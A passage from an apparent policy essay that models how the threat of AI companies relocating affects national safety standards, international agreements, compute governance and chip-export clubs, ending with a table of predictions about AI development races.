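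The United States would probably lose fewer founders to similar controls, because the capital that draws Chinese founders abroad is already American. Losing foreign researchers is the greater worry, as the order to Anthropic showed.

### Giving way to an empty threat

Governments act on their estimates of μ, and most of their information about it comes from companies. Suppose the true value is 0.6, but a government believes it is 0.2. Its rival has a standard of 0.5. The government cuts its own standard from 1 to 0.7 to keep its company, and gives up 1.44. The company would have stayed anyway, because the original gap of 0.5 was smaller than the true μ.

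The government may never discover its mistake, because the company stays after the cut and the cut seems to have worked. If the other government makes the same mistake, standards can fall in both countries without any company moving. So the fact that no companies have left does not show that relocation threats are harmless.

Britain may have made a mistake of this kind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that it delayed a planned AI bill partly because policymakers worried that prescriptive rules might scare off investment. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. OpenAI told the government that investment and talent would flow to places whose rules encouraged AI development. Founders could answer the survey without committing to anything, and OpenAI had an interest in influencing the bill.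 But OpenAI later shelved a British data centre, partly over copyright law, so the fear of losing new investment had some basis even if few companies would have moved.

### Agreements and the countries outside them

If displacement or easy relocation pushes standards down, governments can agree to maintain them. The agreement stops members from undercutting one another, but it makes undercutting more attractive to governments outside it.

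We can add a third country to the example, with the same B and H but no company of its own. The two original countries agree to hold s = 1, and the third stays outside the agreement. By lowering its standard to just below 1 − μ, the outsider attracts both companies, so it gains 2H and still loses only Bμ². It therefore gains by undercutting unless μ is at least √(2H/B), which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71. At μ = 0.6, the two members would have kept high standards without any agreement, but the outsider would still undercut them. With four members and one company in each, the threshold reaches 1. An outsider that cares less about safety has even more reason to lower its standard.

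This assumes that the outsider has room for everyone, but no country now has room for all the leading developers. The assumption is more realistic for rented computing, because a developer could move that to a non-member without moving its staff.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) consider a scheme in which companies that rent out computing power would identify their largest AI customers, keep records and cut off those that broke the rules. They warn that if one country adopted the scheme alone, providers and their customers might move to places with less oversight. Some governments might deliberately attract them, and the riskiest projects would have the most reason to move.

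One proposed safeguard is a club in which only members can buy the most advanced chips. A company that moved outside the club could not replace or expand its hardware, which makes moving far more expensive. The club would also slow rival developers that were never inside, so unlike most other measures, it addresses both relocation and displacement.

Such a club works only while its members control the supply of advanced chips, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could damage the American chip industry. Chinese customers have already got around existing controls by leasing and smuggling restricted chips in large quantities, mostly through South-East Asia, according to Hindustan Times. A club would therefore have to monitor who used the chips as well as where its members sold them.

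Members can also apply their rules to companies wherever they operate. If a rule covers every data centre that an American cloud provider owns, a developer can't avoid it by renting from the same provider in a non-member country. The developer would have to find a provider from outside the club, and that provider would need chips.

Heim and colleagues say further work is needed on how far businesses would go to avoid oversight. In the example's terms, nobody has measured μ. The estimates for compute, staff and data suggest μ is high for a whole frontier developer and low for rented computing, so an agreement should guard most carefully against work that can be moved over the internet.

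### Which predictions survive

The table sorts the main predictions by what they require of movement.

| Prediction | Does it depend on movement? |
|---|---|
| Companies cut precautions to get ahead of rivals | No, they can race from where they are |
| One company's restraint does little to slow the race | No, its rivals need only carry on |
| States that are nearly level are tempted to race | No |
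| Strict rules cost a country some ground to lax rivals | No |
| Governments undercut each other's rules to attract companies | Yes, moving must be cheap compared with what the company would save |
| Non-members attract developers away from an agreement | Yes, though sending computing abroad may be enough |
| Threats to leave weaken rules | Only governments' belief in it matters |
| A common rule slows the race | Moving must be costly, or the rule must follow those who leave |

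Making movement costly therefore removes one reason for weak rules but does not stop the race. Gan's recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Preventing the signatories from leaving the country would not change that incentive, though it would help to enforce a common limit on speed.
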